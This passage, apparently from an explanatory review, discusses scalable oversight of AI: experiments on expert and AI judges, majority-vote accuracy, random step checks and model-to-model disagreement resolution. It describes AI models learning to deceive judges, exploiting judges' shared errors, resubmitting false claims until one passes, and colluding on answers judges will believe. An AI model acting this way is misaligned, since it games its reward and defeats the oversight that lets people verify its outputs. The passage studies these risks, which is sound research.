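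Even an accurate measurement may not apply to the questions developers care about. For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers showed twelve experts an AI's scores for teaching videos, after replacing 26 of the scores with deliberate errors. They used only errors that an expert could verify by watching the video, so that they could count a missed error as a mistake. The test therefore provides little evidence about errors that even a careful expert couldn't verify.

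As a partial solution, Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests using questions that experts can answer but the judges can't. For example, two physicists might debate a question in their field before a judge who knows no physics. Bowkis and colleagues add that researchers could use completed research whose results came out after the AI's training data ends. Both methods provide harder questions with known answers, but they are still limited to questions that someone has been able to answer.

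Irving and Askell want to know whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another. They are encouraged by research on "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years. If some people are similarly good at judging arguments, developers might be able to find or train "superjudges". Irving and Askell think the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer between subjects, even though expertise often doesn't.

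Their own informal trials show how easily a test can mislead. In one game, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel to the judge. The honest player usually won. But a judge could also expose the liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. This works because people find it hard to invent details quickly, but an AI might not. In another trial, about theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and the honest expert didn't realise it, so she picked the liar.

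Irving and Askell add that the persuaders must be experienced and trying hard to win. Honest people might beat inexperienced liars in a test, but a model trained on the same judges' decisions would learn to lie better.

### When more judges help

Combining judges can turn a small truth advantage into a large one. If eleven judges are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes, the chance that a majority is right is the chance that at least six of them are:

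P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, for k from 6 to 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from eleven. This comes to 75%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time.

Mistakes usually aren't independent, because some questions mislead nearly everyone. Suppose each judge is right 75% of the time on two thirds of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 60% of the time overall, but adding judges helps much less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

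| Number of judges | Each right 60% of the time, independent | Each right 40% of the time, independent | Right 60% on average, with a third of questions misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 67% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 67% |

A larger panel gets almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy can't rise above two thirds. Training makes this worse, because it rewards a model for finding more of the errors the panel's members share.

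A small experiment in *The Compliance Gap* (2026) shows that a majority vote can be badly wrong. Volunteers judged which AI responses had followed instructions about how to carry out a task, and the majority failed to recognise any of the 15 that had. Judging the responses was meant to be very hard, so the result isn't typical, but more volunteers of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped.

AISI is looking for better ways to combine people's judgements. In its research agenda *Cognitive Science*, AISI asks whether developers should give more weight to confident judges, let judges discuss an answer before rating it, or give them more time to think. It also asks whether people judge an AI's answers better when they can question the AI. Giving confident judges more weight helps only if they are more likely to be right, and people were no better at spotting lies when they felt sure.

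*The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, describes errors that voting wouldn't remove. For example, adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two others people prefer. If every judge sees the same options, all of them may shift in the same direction, and asking more people the same question would hide the problem. Showing different judges different sets of options would reveal it.

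AI judges could make a panel more varied. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers accepted an AI's rating when its confidence was above a threshold and otherwise used human ratings. This saves people's time for cases where the AI's confidence is low, but they never see its confident mistakes. Adding people also doesn't reliably improve on an AI that is better than they are. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both only where people were better than the AI.

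### Judging one step at a time

Developers can also give the same judges an easier job by having them judge single steps instead of whole arguments, as William_S suggested. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out what this can guarantee when the person checking the steps sometimes makes mistakes.

In one example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once. She picks one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

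Suppose there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one. Each draw has at least a 1/J chance of picking a broken requirement, and she carries out the check correctly with probability at least c. The chance that a bad schedule passes n checks is then at most

(1 − c/J)ⁿ

This holds whatever the AI says, because it can't influence the draw. If the AI supplies the right entries with probability at least a, the chance that a good schedule passes is at least

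(ac)ⁿ

Adding checks lowers both numbers, because each check is another chance to catch a false claim or wrongly reject a true one. With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, the organiser needs 332 passed checks to limit the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%. Even if the AI never makes a mistake, the guaranteed chance of accepting a good schedule is then almost zero. The true chance may be higher, because the formula counts every slip by the organiser as a rejection. She would do better to check each requirement twice. That takes only 200 checks and, if her slips are independent, misses a broken requirement 1% of the time.

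Random checks work much better when each one is likely to expose any error. One example is checking the product of two large grids of numbers. A quick test multiplies the original grids and the claimed answer by the same random numbers and compares the results, which exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assume that the AI and the person each do their part correctly about 99% of the time. Five tests then accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time and a right one at least 91% of the time, a likelihood ratio of at least 28. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, a person who spent the same effort redoing the whole multiplication could have a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong answer.

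A judge with a ratio of 28 would provide an excellent training signal, but no one has tested whether people can be this reliable. An earlier experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite is discouraging. Saunders and colleagues (2020) showed each judge only one step of an argument. The judges caught some bad arguments, but they disagreed so much about individual steps that their combined verdict was unreliable.

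Zhang and colleagues did test AI models in a looser version of the procedure, without random checks or a fixed standard for acceptance. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers to graduate-level science questions. Haiku accepted 67% of Sonnet's right first answers unchanged and 15% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 4.5. On the harder questions of the test Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. That difference could be chance, but right answers no longer had an advantage. With a stronger pair of models, right answers were still accepted at about twice the rate of wrong ones on the same test.

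The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim. If each version of a false claim has a 5% chance of passing an independent review, an AI that can keep submitting new versions has about an even chance of getting one accepted within 14 attempts. Developers would need to count the failed attempts against the AI.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that splitting a safety assessment into parts would still leave questions of judgement, such as how much we can learn about one AI from an experiment on another. The answers may all depend on the same doubtful assumption, so the assessment could be overconfident even if a judge has evaluated each part correctly.

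### Judging only the point of disagreement

A judge may have less to do if two AI systems first try to resolve their disagreement. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had pairs of models discuss 620 difficult multiple-choice questions that one model had answered correctly and the other incorrectly. In each round, the models looked for the point their disagreement depended on, then each model kept its answer or adopted the other's. After at most five rounds, a weaker AI judge read the discussion and chose an answer.

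The judges were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which the models had to defend their first answers. When the two models each made their case without discussion, the judges were right 57.0% of the time. On their own, the judges got 19.6% of the questions right.

These judges rarely had to choose between competing answers, though, because the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases. The judges then accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than the full procedure. The procedure could still be useful, since a developer may not know which model is stronger, but it mostly measures how well two models correct each other.

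Jiang and colleagues assume the models are broadly honest, and warn of "agreement traps", in which both models settle on the wrong answer. The researchers didn't use the method in training. If developers rewarded models for reaching an agreement that the judge accepts, both models could earn more reward by agreeing on whatever the judge would most easily believe. Debate is meant to prevent this, so developers could perhaps use cooperation to find the point of disagreement and debate to settle it, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test that combination.

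### Questions that nobody can check

Some questions, such as whether a war was justified or how much animals' suffering matters, have no answer key, test or decisive step, but judges still prefer some answers to others. Suppose 60% of judges prefer one answer and 40% prefer the other. The reward model will score the popular answer about 0.41 higher. In the idealised version of RLHF, a model that began by giving both answers equally often will give the popular one 98% of the time if β, the strength of training, is 10. Users would then see near-certainty even though the judges were divided.

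Developers can avoid this by training the model to describe the disagreement. A survey can measure how people divide on a question, so developers could reward the model for predicting the split accurately and for giving each side's reasons in a form that side's supporters accept. This keeps minority views visible, but it doesn't show which side is right. If AI systems have already persuaded many people of one answer, the survey will reflect that too.

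Developers could also leave the verdict out of training and reward only the parts of an answer that people can check, such as whether quotations are accurate and calculations are correct. The model would then be less likely to learn which conclusions judges like. But it would still reach conclusions based on the rest of its training, and accurate statements can support a false conclusion, as the truthful arguments for conspiracy theories did.

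When people disagree about what an AI should do, Irving and Askell suggest that it choose an action that is reasonable whoever turns out to be right, or wait while people think further. They acknowledge that this isn't always possible. A driver whose brakes fail has to swerve left or right, even if she doesn't know which is better. They think inaction is usually a safe alternative over the longer term, since it leaves people no worse off than if they had no powerful AI.

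Waiting is a good option when people are deciding whether to release a new AI, because they can hold it back if they can't tell whether it is safe. But they have to realise that they can't tell. Bowkis and colleagues are most worried about safety research that contains serious mistakes but convinces every reviewer, in which case nobody would see a reason to wait.
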